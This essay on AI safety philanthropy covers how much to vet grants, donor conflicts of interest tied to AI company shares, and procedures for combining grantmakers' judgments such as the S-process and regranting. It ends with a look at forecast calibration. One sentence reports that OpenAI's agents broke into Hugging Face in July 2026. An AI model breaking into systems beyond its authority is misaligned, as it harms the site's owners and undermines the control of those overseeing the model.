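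He also thinks donors will give more if skilled people are available to vet projects. That seems likely for new donors who have full-time jobs at AI companies. But if every new grantmaker calls the same few referees, the field will process more proposals without getting many more independent opinions. AI models can do some of the reading, but they can't replace a candid conversation with an applicant's former colleague.

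Deciding quickly on small grants would save hours immediately. For a $50,000 grant with the same odds as the $1 million one, even a perfect check would be worth only $40,000, the value of eight hours' work, and a real check would be worth less. A funder could reasonably decide after an hour's reading and one call, as long as the worst likely outcome is that the money achieves nothing.

The share of good applications may fall once people learn that a fund rarely checks, because more weak projects will apply. If it falls from 20% to 10%, each $50,000 grant made without investigation will, on average, be worth $25,000 less than the bar requires. The fund can discourage weak applications by thoroughly investigating a random tenth of its small grants and telling applicants that it does so. The fund will also learn whether its quick decisions are getting worse.

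Milestones let the funder learn from the work itself. Suppose the funder pays $200,000 of the $1 million at the start and the rest only if the project reaches a milestone that 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones would reach. If an unfinished project is worth nothing, the expected gain is $0.34 million. This is less than with the 60-hour check, but setting and judging the milestone might take only ten hours.

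| Approach to the $1 million proposal | Staff hours | Gain before staff time | Gain after staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund it blind | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Short check | 10 | $0.32M | $0.27M |
| Long check | 60 | $0.48M | $0.18M |
| $200,000 first, the rest at a milestone | 10 | $0.34M | $0.29M |
| Wait six months for news | 0 | $0.16M | $0.16M |

The milestone comes out slightly ahead of the short check, but different assumptions could easily change the order. If the first payment had to be $500,000 because the team needs to hire people before it can show anything, the gain before staff time would fall to $0.14 million. People are also harder to recruit for a job that may end in six months.

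A badly chosen milestone can spoil the research. If the two researchers get their second payment only when their monitor catches 90% of attacks, they have a reason to test it against easy ones. The funder should instead pay once the researchers have tested the monitor against attacks designed by an outsider and reported the result, whatever it is.

Larger grants to proven groups require less investigation per dollar. Manifund (2025) lists $60 million to MATS and $25 million each to BlueDot and FAR, over two to three years, as examples of Open Philanthropy's funding. Sixty hours spent investigating a $25 million grant is 2.4 hours per million dollars, and the grantmaker can use the group's record to answer many of the questions they would have to ask a newcomer.

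A group's track record shows what it did with its earlier budget, but its next $10 million may pay for weaker staff or a programme it has never run. At $5,000 an hour, even 200 hours spent investigating how the group would use the new money would cost only $1 million, and would be worth it if it saved the funder from wasting more than a tenth of that money. A funder that gives only to proven groups will also miss new ones that could become as successful as MATS.

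Waiting helps only if the funder expects to learn something in the meantime; otherwise the funder risks losing good applicants for no benefit. The last row of the table shows the gain from waiting six months if the news by then is as informative as the long check, but half the good applicants have taken other jobs while the weak ones are still available. That gain is a third of what the long check would have produced.

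Manifund's list of faults in current grantmaking includes slowness, restrictions, budgets based on what a project costs rather than what it is worth, and "funder chicken", in which each funder waits for another to pay. One funder can end the wait by making an offer of half the budget that expires on a set date.

### When thin evidence is enough

A grantmaker might act on thin evidence to save time, but also because more investigation often wouldn't answer the main question. A month of interviews won't show whether the two researchers' monitor would work on future models. If the remaining doubt depends on a forecast about AI, she may as well decide now.

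The first hours of an investigation are often the most useful. Hazell says that many important areas have had little attention even at a funder with ten years' experience, and that a week or so of shallow study can turn up exciting opportunities. If he is right, a grantmaker with 60 spare hours might do more good by taking a first look at a neglected subject than by finishing one thorough report. The 12-day approval of the mathematics institute suggests that large grants don't always need long investigations, although such a quick decision may rest on years of knowledge about the subject and the people.

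This reasoning works best when the worst outcome is a wasted grant. Suppose a $50,000 project on dangerous biology has a 2% chance of causing harm as bad as wasting $5 million. The expected harm is $100,000, twice the size of the grant. A check that prevents three-quarters of that harm is worth $75,000, which justifies up to 15 hours of investigation, whereas eight hours was too long for a harmless project of the same size.

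The time a funder spends on a proposal should depend on the possible harm as well as the budget. But if a specialist can't tell whether a project would do more harm than good, another 50 hours of investigation may not help. The funder can ask for a safer version of the project or decline the proposal.

### When scrutiny of AI companies depends on their share price

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach. Coefficient Giving had given Redwood $36 million in November 2025. Berger told Smith that this kind of expertise would not exist without philanthropy.

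If donors with shares in AI companies pay for more of this work, its budget will depend partly on the value of the companies it examines. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of the most advanced AI is coming to depend on these companies' valuations. If an investigation found a serious danger and the share price fell, donors would have less money for the next one.

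The sums can change quickly. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, closed their first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), and closed the next day at $88.30. The 5% of shares that the company has committed to its fund lost about $15 billion in value between the opening and the second day's close, several times what AI safety grantmakers direct in a year. In 2022, the FTX Future Fund promised AI safety groups large sums, but it collapsed that November with the cryptocurrency exchange that had made its backers rich.

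Donors can also have a conflict of interest without meaning to influence anyone. An Anthropic employee who still holds shares may lose money if an audit of Anthropic goes badly, and may gain if one of OpenAI goes badly. Even a donor who plans to give everything away has a reason to want a high share price, which would let her give more. Applicants may guess at these preferences and leave out the projects most likely to embarrass the donor's employer.

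Good Ventures still supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, but Tuna told Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre, that more outside donors are joining all the time. Berger rejects the label "Anthropic Foundation" for his organisation and says it doesn't have the same personal stakes as the companies' leaders. The conflict of interest will become more serious if donors who still hold AI shares come to supply much of its budget.

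Donors can weaken the link between a watchdog's budget and the AI companies it monitors by selling their shares before pledging the money and by paying several years of the budget in advance. A funder can also pay for audits of AI companies with money from people who have no stake in them, and use donations from shareholders for other work. Three years' funding in the bank would protect a group like Redwood better than a larger pledge of unsold shares.

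## Combining several judges' views into one decision

A funder with several grantmakers has to turn their opinions into one decision, and the same opinions can lead to very different grants depending on how the funder combines them. Suppose a theorist asks for $100,000 to spend a year on a mathematical account of AI systems that accept correction. Of the five people who judge his proposal, Ruth thinks it is ten times as valuable as the funder requires, and the other four think it is worthless.

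Suppose Ruth thinks a proposal is worth ten times the funder's bar and four other judges think it is worth nothing. If all five are equally likely to be right, the proposal's expected value is twice the bar, and the funder should fund it. The winner's curse, the tendency of the highest estimate to be too high, is a reason to trust Ruth less than the others, but the grant still clears the bar if she has more than a 10% chance of being right. Her opinion can decide the outcome or have no effect on it, depending on the funder's procedure.

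### One investigator and one approver

At Coefficient Giving, where a typical grant needs one investigator and one approver, the theorist's chances would depend mostly on who investigated his proposal. Only Ruth would recommend it, so if each of the five is equally likely to investigate and the approver accepts 80% of recommendations, he has a 16% chance of getting the full $100,000. If Ruth does investigate, the approver may never learn that her four colleagues disagree. An applicant can exploit this by finding out which grantmaker already likes his kind of work and giving her arguments that will persuade the approver.

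*Considerations against s-process philanthropy* quotes a comment by Habryka, who helped design the Survival and Flourishing Fund's procedure. He argues that a foundation's staff share a reputation, so they have a reason to present a united front to the donor and to protect each other from criticism.

The essay leaves the question open, and lists advantages of a permanent staff. One person can follow an organisation for years and advise it. Staff can move fast, keep sensitive reasoning private, and make a grant conditional on the grantee doing or stopping something. Temporary evaluators can do much less of this, because a grantee doesn't know whether those evaluators will have any influence next year.

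### Averaging the amounts

In 2019 Open Philanthropy tried using a committee to decide grants to some of its largest grantees in effective altruism, a movement that aims to work out how to do the most good. The Committee for Effective Altruism Support consisted of staff and trusted outside advisers who knew the organisations. According to MIRI, the average of the members' votes set the size of each grant, in place of a single programme officer's recommendation.

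MIRI, whose research had divided Open Philanthropy's reviewers in 2016 and 2017, received $2,112,500 over two years in the first round. An addition in November 2019 raised the total to $2,652,500, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019). The committee's 2020 grant to MIRI was $7,703,750, nearly three times as much.

Open Philanthropy explained the two grants to MIRI in almost the same words. Each time it said that its view of the basic pros and cons was much the same as in earlier write-ups, and that the committee's combined judgments had set the amount. Readers therefore can't tell whether most members had become more favourable to MIRI or one member had become much more favourable. On a committee of five, one member could raise the average by $5 million by raising her own figure by $25 million.

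In the theorist's case, one vote for $100,000 and four for nothing average $20,000, which would fund about ten weeks of a year's work. An organisation of MIRI's size can use a fifth of what it asked for by hiring fewer people, but a researcher can't leave his job for ten weeks' pay. Averaging therefore works better for deciding how much to give an established organisation than for deciding whether to fund something new.

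Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If Ruth expects the other four judges to propose $0, she can propose $500,000 and bring the average up to $100,000. The theorist can help by asking for $500,000, which makes Ruth's figure look reasonable. A committee could prevent this by using the median, the middle vote, but the theorist would then get nothing.

### Voting with scores

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers voted on applications. *Our grantmaking process*, by a team that made grants under that fund before running its own, describes a similar system. A principal investigator writes an assessment and scores the application from −5 to +5. The other managers can then read the application and the assessment and add their own scores. The application succeeds if the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3.

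If Ruth gives the theorist +5 and the other four judges give him 0, his average is 1, which is below the threshold of 2.5, so he gets nothing. He would need +5 from three of the five judges if the other two still gave him 0. A proposal that everyone rates +3 would pass, even if nobody thinks it exceptional. The scale also stops at +5, so Ruth can't show that she thinks this proposal is ten times as good as another one she scored +5.

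Negative scores give opponents a lot of power. Four scores of +4 and one of −5 average 2.2, so one manager can block a project that all her colleagues like. That is useful if she has noticed a real danger, but it also lets her block a project merely because she dislikes the approach.

The result can also depend on who has time to vote. If Ruth is the investigator and only one sceptic adds a score, the average is 2.5, which is the lower threshold. Voters read her assessment before they score, so their scores are not independent of hers. The managers could score the application before reading her assessment, but they would know less about the project.

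An applicant under this system does best by removing anything a judge might dislike. The theorist could replace his most original idea with a survey of existing work and get five scores of +3.

### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls its procedure the S-process, where S stands for simulation. Its designers wanted it to fund projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, rather than those that every evaluator likes, according to the fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*.

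The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations* says that a round begins with the funders agreeing on four to twelve recommenders. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who was a recommender in 2021, reports that Tallinn drew up a list of candidates and chose from it partly by rules of thumb and partly at random. Tallinn wanted a range of perspectives and a mix of new and returning people.

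Each recommender then draws a curve for every organisation she assesses, showing how much good each additional dollar would do. In 2021, recommenders drew each curve by choosing three settings: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the value falls in between. The recommenders hold several meetings, vote on what to discuss, and revise their curves until the last meeting ends.

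The software gives each recommender a share of the budget, and Tallinn sets the size of each share by deciding how far to defer to that recommender. The software then simulates the recommenders taking turns. On each turn, a recommender assigns $1,000 to the organisation where the next dollar would be most valuable, according to that recommender's curve. The simulation counts money that others have already assigned, so a recommender won't fund something a colleague has covered. Tallinn has the final say on the grants.

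Suppose Ruth and a second recommender, Sam, each have $150,000 and take turns assigning $50,000 at a time. The table shows the value each places on each successive $50,000, in multiples of the bar.

| Organisation | Ruth: first, second, third $50,000 | Sam: first, second, third $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Theorist | 11, 9, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Auditing group | 6, 4, 2 | 7, 5, 2 |
| Training programme | 1, 1, 0 | 4, 3, 1 |

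Ruth gives the first $50,000 to the theorist, a grant she rates at 11, and Sam gives the next $50,000 to the auditing group, a grant he rates at 7. Ruth then gives the theorist a second $50,000. Sam does the same for the auditors, because he rates their second grant at 5 and a first grant to the training programme at 4. The theorist now has all he needs, so Ruth gives the auditors a third $50,000, and Sam gives $50,000 to the training programme. The auditors end up with $150,000, the theorist with $100,000 and the training programme with $50,000.

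Sam's low opinion of the theorist made no difference. The theorist would still get $100,000 if the funder cut Ruth's share to that amount, but only $50,000 if it cut her share to $50,000. If there were five recommenders with $100,000 each, Ruth could fund him in full even if the other four gave him nothing.

Recommenders can game this procedure too. Suppose Ruth really values the auditors' first $50,000 at 12. If she enters 12, she pays for it herself, and each organisation ends up with $100,000. If she enters 6, Sam pays for it instead, and the result is the same as above. Entering 6 therefore moves $50,000 from the training programme, where she values it at 1, to the auditors, where she values it at 2.

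### Mowshowitz's account from inside

Mowshowitz was one of six recommenders in the second round of 2021, which distributed $9.6 million. He found many chances to use such strategies, but thought everyone tried to answer honestly. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), he writes that the fund is unusually good at keeping people from gaming the system and at shutting out those who try. The S-process therefore depends on trust between recommenders as well as on its algorithm, and a platform that copies the software won't automatically have that trust.

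Mowshowitz was more worried about the incentives for applicants. If a recommender draws the value of each extra dollar as a straight line falling from the first useful dollar to the last, an organisation looks better when it claims it can spend more. Suppose she funds every organisation until the next dollar is worth half as much as the first. An applicant who can use $200,000 gets $100,000, and one who claims to be able to use $400,000 gets $200,000 for the same project. Mowshowitz advised applicants who simply wanted money to ask for a lot, with a credible story about how they would spend it.

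Applicants also benefited from fitting a familiar type of project and knowing insiders, because recommenders had little time and relied on impressions they already had. But recommenders had to recuse themselves if a connection was too close. Mowshowitz had to stay out of the decision on Lightcone, Habryka's organisation, and believes this cost it a decent amount of money. Another applicant lost some money because it didn't correct a faulty calculation of its impact. Mowshowitz redid the calculation and still found plenty of impact. He was willing to overlook the error, partly because he thought grantmakers pushed organisations into making such claims.

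In 2021 the recommenders had more money than they could find good uses for, and any one of them, given the whole budget, would have returned a substantial part of it. Most applicants therefore only had to convince one recommender that their project was better than nothing. That has probably changed, since Mowshowitz reports in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that there were plenty of worthy applications in 2024 and even more good ones in 2025.

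The 2021 procedure made little distinction between a recommender who thought a project useless and one who thought it harmful, since neither would fund it and neither could stop a colleague from funding it. In practice, the recommenders listened to each other's warnings, and many projects that someone considered harmful went unfunded. Mowshowitz suggested letting recommenders enter negative values that everyone could see. This would help a recommender who feared that a theorist's work would speed up dangerous AI, but one who only doubted that the work was useful would have no reason to enter a negative value.

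The S-process also protects the donor from grant-seekers. Mowshowitz says Tallinn created the fund largely so that he could truthfully tell people he didn't make the decisions, and wouldn't have to wonder whether they were talking to him for his money. This gives applicants a reason to court the recommenders instead, and three of the twelve recommenders in 2025 stayed anonymous.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

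By 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had divided its recommenders into three groups, with six on the main track and three each on the freedom and fairness tracks, which it had added in 2024. The fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) explains that left-leaning or right-leaning movements tend to champion some values, and that these values do badly when a decision needs consensus. It adds that reviewers who hold such a value strongly would give its supporters a fairer hearing.

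The fund also added a simulated thirteenth judge, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, whose curves are the average of the other twelve judges'. Its value for the theorist would be twice the bar, so his grant would depend on what else was available at that level.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,014,000 for PIBBSS, a research organisation, with $1,002,000 coming from the freedom track and nothing from the synthetic judge. FAR AI, another research group, got $919,000, including $676,000 from the synthetic judge. PIBBSS looks like the theorist, with a few strong supporters, and FAR AI like a project that many people moderately favour. The other recommenders may also have valued PIBBSS, but once the freedom track had covered its needs, another dollar for it would have been worth little on anyone's curve.

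The synthetic judge directed about a tenth of the money, $3.58 million of $34.33 million. The three freedom recommenders directed $13.99 million rather than the $2–4 million the fund had expected, so who sat on that small panel mattered a great deal.

Another new feature gave outside donors some influence. Applicants could take part of their money as a *matching pledge*, which the fund would pay only if other donors gave too, and the algorithm favoured applicants who chose this option. All but $20,000 of the PIBBSS award took this form, so PIBBSS would have received only that $20,000 from the fund if nobody outside it had agreed with the freedom track. An applicant can weaken this test of outside support by claiming the match with a gift that a loyal donor would have made anyway.

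For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund kept the three tracks, planned to distribute $20–40 million, and added separate rounds with their own recommenders for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. The main round had about 200 proposals, up from about 120.

One SFF recommender wrote a harsh review, *SFF is very suboptimal*. The fund had told recommenders to expect 30 hours' work, but the required tasks took far longer. The author thinks he read no application in full, and says recommenders often relied on AI summaries. He also believes some recommenders' curves didn't match their opinions. One experienced recommender's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the recommender changed them after the author objected. Someone who thought he might be that recommender replied that the curves had made more sense in context, but endorsed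 the rest of the criticism.

Staff answered that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 proposals and had divided up the detailed work. That makes the workload more reasonable but doesn't show that the curves were right. A wrong curve is a serious problem in the S-process because the software uses it directly to allocate money, whereas in a vote or a conversation a colleague might notice that a number looked odd. The author still guessed that the fund's grants achieve over half of what a better system could achieve with the same budget.

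The theorist would also need a fiscal sponsor, because the fund can't support an individual without one. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* says the S-process suits organisations better than people who need small sums.

Habryka's new platform, Lightcone Commons, may suit individual applicants better because it handles grants to individuals. It expects to distribute about $20 million in its first round and pays evaluators 2% of the amount they recommend. This could attract people who would not do 30 hours of work unpaid. But an evaluator earns $20,000 for recommending $1 million in grants whether or not the projects succeed, so she has a reason to recommend large grants that funders already like. Funders can counter this by ignoring her recommendations next time.

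### Giving each judge a budget

Regranting removes the need for a joint decision. If Ruth has a budget of $100,000, she can give it all to the theorist without persuading anybody. On Manifund, the sceptics can read the proposal and criticise it in public, but she decides. If she has only $50,000, the theorist has to find another regranter who agrees with Ruth to provide the rest.

The best-known forerunner was the FTX Future Fund's 2022 regranting programme. The fund gave budgets to many people it trusted, called regranters, and its staff checked the grants they proposed. Although the regranters made separate judgments, their budgets all depended on one fortune, and the programme ended when the fund collapsed.

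The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets 30 to 40 people, called speculators, approve *speculation grants* at any time of year. Most recipients have the money within a month of approval, while the main process takes about five months from deadline to decision. Speculators approved over $8 million in April and May 2026. The fund later settles these grants in a full round and pays money back into the speculators' budgets, so they have a reason to predict what the recommenders will like.

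Speculators' predictions are sometimes too generous. In 2025 speculators had already awarded the Secure AI Project $520,000 when the recommenders settled on $383,000. Only applicants with a speculation grant are guaranteed consideration in the full round, so the theorist would need two separate supporters, one speculator and one recommender. Habryka plans to drop the requirement for a speculation grant on *Lightcone Commons*.

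Applicants can exploit regranting by approaching one regranter after another until somebody says yes. If each regranter has a 15% chance of backing an excellent but unusual project and a 5% chance of backing a hopeless one, a single regranter is three times as likely to back the excellent project. If both applicants approach ten regranters who judge independently, the excellent project has an 80% chance of funding and the hopeless one 40%, so the excellent project is only twice as likely to be funded. With 30 regranters, the chances are 99% and 79%, and a grant is hardly any evidence of quality.

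The choice of judges determines much of the outcome. In a Manifund scheme that let members of the effective altruism community allocate small sums, one participant found the animal welfare proposals much more convincing than the mostly AI-related ones about the long-term future. In *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative*, he suggests that his scepticism about AI risk may partly explain this, although the AI proposals also seemed less well constructed.

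### Paying after the work is done

A funder can also offer a prize and decide after the theorist has finished, paying if it considers the results valuable. The five judges don't have to agree beforehand, but the theorist has to live for a year without the money.

An *impact certificate* solves that problem by bringing in an investor. It is a tradable claim to the credit for a project's results, and a funder may buy it if the project goes well. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 30% chance that funders will one day pay $1 million for the theorist's certificate. If she buys it now for $100,000, her expected payout is $300,000. If the sceptics are right, she loses her $100,000 and the funder loses nothing.

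Scott Alexander planned a market of this kind for proposals that his ACX Grants programme had not funded. His announcement, reproduced in the wiki entry *Survival and Flourishing Fund*, lists five potential buyers, including that fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. For legal reasons, investors' profits would go to charity, which limits the market to people who want to give more money away.

Judges may still disagree if the funder pays only after the work is done. If five new judges read the finished theory and split one to four again, the funder will still need a way to combine their opinions. Applicants and investors also have a reason to favour work that looks impressive early and to promote it to likely buyers.

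Funders can more easily reward conduct that anyone can see. Mowshowitz thinks the case for retroactively funding Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project is very strong, because Kokotajlo left OpenAI and gave up what looked like most of his wealth to keep his right to speak publicly.

Certificates can also reward investors for backing harmful projects, because a price can't fall below zero. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of doing $1 million worth of good and a 50% chance of doing $2 million worth of harm. On average it does $500,000 of harm. But if funders will pay $1 million for a success, an investor who puts in $100,000 gets back $500,000 on average and doesn't pay for the damage. Buyers can reduce this danger by refusing certificates for any project that looked too risky when it began, however well it turned out.

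### When one enthusiast should be enough

The theorist is competing with a sound but unexciting project that also costs $100,000. All five judges think that project is worth 1.5 times the bar and would score it +3. The table compares the two.

| Procedure | Theorist: one judge says 10, four say 0 | Rival: all five say 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One investigator and one approver | 16% chance of $100,000 | 80% chance of $100,000 |
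| Average of proposed amounts | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Average score above 2.5 | Nothing | $100,000 |
| S-process, five equal shares of $100,000 | $100,000 | Nothing, if every recommender has a better use for her share |
| Regranting, $100,000 each | $100,000 | Nothing, if every regranter has a better use for her budget |
| Impact certificate | $100,000, if Ruth invests | $100,000, if an investor expects a profit |

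The theorist is the better choice if Ruth has more than a 15% chance of being right. In hits-based giving, a funder that always requires broad agreement will miss many of the best projects. Agreement matters more when a mistake could do damage, because the sceptics may have seen a danger that the enthusiast missed.

A funder can let any one of its grantmakers approve a small, harmless project but require a risky one to pass a vote that allows negative scores. The grantmakers would have to agree on which projects are harmless, but that is usually easier than agreeing on which are excellent.

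## Checking afterwards whether the grants worked

A funder that lets a single enthusiast approve a grant should check later how often its enthusiasts are right. Nobody can observe whether a grant made a catastrophe less likely, but the grantmaker can write down in advance what she expects the grantee to do, and someone can check whether it happened.

### Forecasts written before the money is paid

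Open Philanthropy started recording numerical forecasts in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. Staff who recommend a grant can fill in an optional table of predictions, each with a probability and a deadline, such as a 70% chance that the grantee reaches its first milestone within a year. The grantmaker marks each prediction true or false when the grant comes up for renewal, or after the deadline if the grant doesn't come up for renewal. The probabilities also help whoever approves the grant, who otherwise can't tell whether a colleague's "likely" means 55% or 90%.

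*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analysed these forecasts across all the organisation's causes, not just AI. By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions. Of these, 1,345 were ready for scoring, and staff had marked 743 true or false.

| Stated chance | Predictions scored | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
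| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

The table shows the staff's *calibration*, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. It was good except when they felt almost certain. Only five of the eight events they rated above 90% happened. Eight is a small sample, but by the study's own method the true rate probably lies between 35% and 83%, which is still below 90%.

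A reader, Charles Dillon, noticed smaller errors in the same direction elsewhere, such as very unlikely events happening more often than staff expected. Prieto then fitted a line to all ten points. Perfectly calibrated forecasts would give a slope of 1. The slope was between 0.77 and 0.996, which he took as stronger evidence that staff were somewhat overconfident in general.

### What goes into a Brier score

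The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that didn't as 0. Lower scores are better. Open Philanthropy scored 0.217, while always forecasting 50% would score 0.250.

An invented example shows where such a number comes from. A grantmaker gives a 60% chance that a grantee will hire an engineer, 60% that it will publish a paper and 30% that it will find a second funder. The grantee hires the engineer but does neither of the other things. The squared gaps are 0.16, 0.36 and 0.09, and their average, 0.203, is her Brier score. It has three parts:

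- *Miscalibration* is 0.037. Half of her 60% forecasts came true, a gap of 0.1, and her 30% forecast did not, a gap of 0.3. Squaring the gap for each of the three forecasts and averaging gives 0.037.
- *Resolution* is 0.056. It measures how well her probabilities separate events that happen from events that do not. One event in three happened overall, compared with half of those she rated at 60% and none of those she rated at 30%. The squared differences from one-third average 0.056.
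- *Base uncertainty* is 0.222. This is what she would have scored by saying one-third every time, and her skill has no effect on it.

Resolution improves the score, so it has a minus sign:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + base uncertainty

0.203 = 0.037 − 0.056 + 0.222

In his workshop slides, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (Prieto, 2022), Prieto splits the organisation's score in the same way:

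0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250

Miscalibration was close to zero, but resolution was also low compared with the 0.250 a perfect forecaster would have reached. Staff would have got the same resolution by sorting their predictions into two equal piles, with 69% coming true in one and 31% in the other. Resolution matters more than calibration for choosing grants. A grantmaker who gives every project a 50% chance may be perfectly calibrated, but no one could use her forecasts to decide which project to fund.

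Staff produced most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes, which may explain the low resolution. Untrained volunteers in a large forecasting tournament scored about the same, 0.21, although they answered different questions and could update their answers. According to the slides, staff also did not seem to be getting more accurate over time.

### Staff chose the questions and marked the answers

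Grantmakers usually score their own predictions, because they are the ones in touch with the grantees. They may choose events that are easy to predict, or give themselves the benefit of the doubt when an outcome is unclear. Prieto warns that both can happen subconsciously.

Lenient marking could account for the whole advantage over always saying 50%. A 70% forecast adds 0.09 to the sum of squared gaps if marked true and 0.49 if marked false, so the advantage would disappear if a stricter judge changed about 60 such forecasts (one in twelve of the 743) from true to false. There is no evidence of leniency on that scale, but nobody outside the organisation has re-marked a sample. Another 487 predictions were overdue, many because they concerned grants that staff might renew. The overdue predictions may differ from those already scored.

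One reader suggested that a colleague should read each recommendation and choose what to predict. Prieto replied that Open Philanthropy was testing something similar, but that writing good questions requires a lot of confidential background, which grantmakers have little time to supply.

The subject of the predictions is a bigger limitation than how they are marked. Five of the seven published examples concern a grantee's hiring and expansion, its progress on a task, an expert's opinion of its work or the funder's wish to renew. None mentions AI. A grantmaker who is good at predicting such things knows her grantees, which is useful, but her score doesn't measure whether their work reduces catastrophic risk. For the two researchers with the sabotage monitor, she could also forecast whether an AI company will change its monitoring because of their tests.

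The 2022 figures appear to be the latest the organisation has published. Coefficient Giving closed its fund for forecasting research in March 2026, but says its own grantmakers still often make predictions about grants. Its technical AI safety team has tripled since Prieto's study, so his figures may be a poor guide to today's staff. GiveWell is more open, publishing the forecasts for each grant. In 2024 it put some of them on Metaculus, a website where outsiders can make their own predictions.

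### The Future of Life Institute's call of 2015

Open Philanthropy's contribution to a 2015 call for proposals by the Future of Life Institute is one of the few AI safety grants with a public record of both the original reasons and a review of the results. The institute, an all-volunteer nonprofit at the time, had held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico that January. Elon Musk then gave it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and it offered about $6 million of this in the call.

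Nearly 300 applicants responded to the Future of Life Institute's call for proposals. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that staff read the first-round proposals and concluded that good ones would go unfunded, so they added $1,186,000. The institute funded 37 projects. Three were about AI systems that learn what people want by watching their behaviour, and others dealt with AI systems that explain their decisions, the economic effects of AI, and human control of weapons. Open Philanthropy staff also wanted academics to feel that applying had been worth their time, because this was the first formal call in the field.

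Open Philanthropy also recorded its difficulties with the institute, which had a reason to point out weak proposals as a partner but also wanted to make the whole set look good because it was raising money. The institute gave Open Philanthropy an estimate of the number of high-quality proposals, based on a poll of reviewers. When Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals, they found significantly fewer very strong ones than they had expected from the estimate.

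The institute advised finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to win. Some applicants with strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, and Open Philanthropy suspected that the modest sums and the long application had contributed. It thought these withdrawals might partly explain why deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. Deep learning went on to produce today's most capable AI systems, so the gap looks more serious now than it did in 2015.

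### Which projects did Open Philanthropy's money cause?

Two years later, Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) tried to work out what the grant had changed. When Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, about eight of the 37 projects fell below the funding cutoff, so staff could reasonably credit the grant with those, though the institute might have funded some of them anyway by giving others less.

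The funder had also influenced the selection through its adviser Dario Amodei, who sat on the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten went through, and four of these won grants. Staff believed all four would have dropped out without him. That influence came from his time and judgment rather than directly from the $1,186,000, and the four grants may overlap with the eight.

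The apparent cost per project depends heavily on which projects are counted. The money comes to $32,000 each across all 37 projects, but $148,000 each if only eight are counted. A funder that adds money to an existing call pays for the projects nearest the cut-off, so the quality of the best winners is little evidence of what its own money bought.

From the grantees' own first-year reports, staff thought six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Across the whole call, they thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and seemed unlikely to have happened without the call. It probably would not have funded the six policy and strategy projects. Another eight grants went to people or groups in the effective altruism community who might well have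 done similar work anyway. Staff had low confidence in these ratings because they had not studied the projects in depth.

They were also reviewing their own work. Daniel Dewey had helped the institute run the call before he became Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI, and Howie Lempel had been Open Philanthropy's main contact with the institute. They were still candid about their doubts. Lempel thought the benefits were worth the money but was less sure that they were worth the substantial time he had spent. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about researchers who describe their existing work as AI safety without changing it.

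A stronger test would have been to find out whether the applicants who narrowly missed funding did their proposed research anyway. The institute had their names and proposals, so this would mainly have required a few weeks of someone's time.

### What renewals, papers and jobs show

Funders more often rely on signs that are easier to collect, such as whether a grant was renewed. A renewal shows that the grantmaker still wants to fund the group after watching it for a year or more. Her judgement is informed, but she also chose the group in the first place, and she may renew because the standard for funding has fallen or because nobody else works on the problem. One of Open Philanthropy's sample predictions gives an 80% chance that "we will want to renew" the grant, which is an outcome the forecaster can help bring about.

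Checking results only at renewal also makes a funder's record look better than it is. Suppose a funder renews 60 of its 100 grants, and 80% of the forecasts about those grants came true, compared with 40% for the other 40. If it checks only the renewed grants, it will find a success rate of 80%, but the rate for all 100 is 64%.

A count of peer-reviewed papers shows that grantees finished work that passed review. The Future of Life Institute reported 43 such papers from the 2015 call. Researchers can raise the count by splitting one result into three papers or by listing work they would have done anyway. The institute also reported 87 workshops, including ones that grantees had only taken part in. Open Philanthropy used the two figures only as a rough guide to how many researchers had come across AI safety ideas, and they aren't good evidence of much more.

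Training programmes often report how many alumni work in AI safety, as MATS does. The figure shows that employers want the alumni, but it depends heavily on who answers the survey. If 70 of 100 alumni reply and 56 of them work in the field, the programme can report 80%. If only 9 of the 30 who didn't reply work in the field, the true figure is 65%. The programme can also raise the figure by counting every job at an AI company as safety work.

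Beyond these counts, a grantmaker can ask each grantee to name one person outside the project who made a different decision because of it, and then call that person. An honest grantee may have nobody to name after a year, especially in theoretical work, so a blank answer shouldn't count heavily against a young project.

### Giving What We Can's look inside Longview

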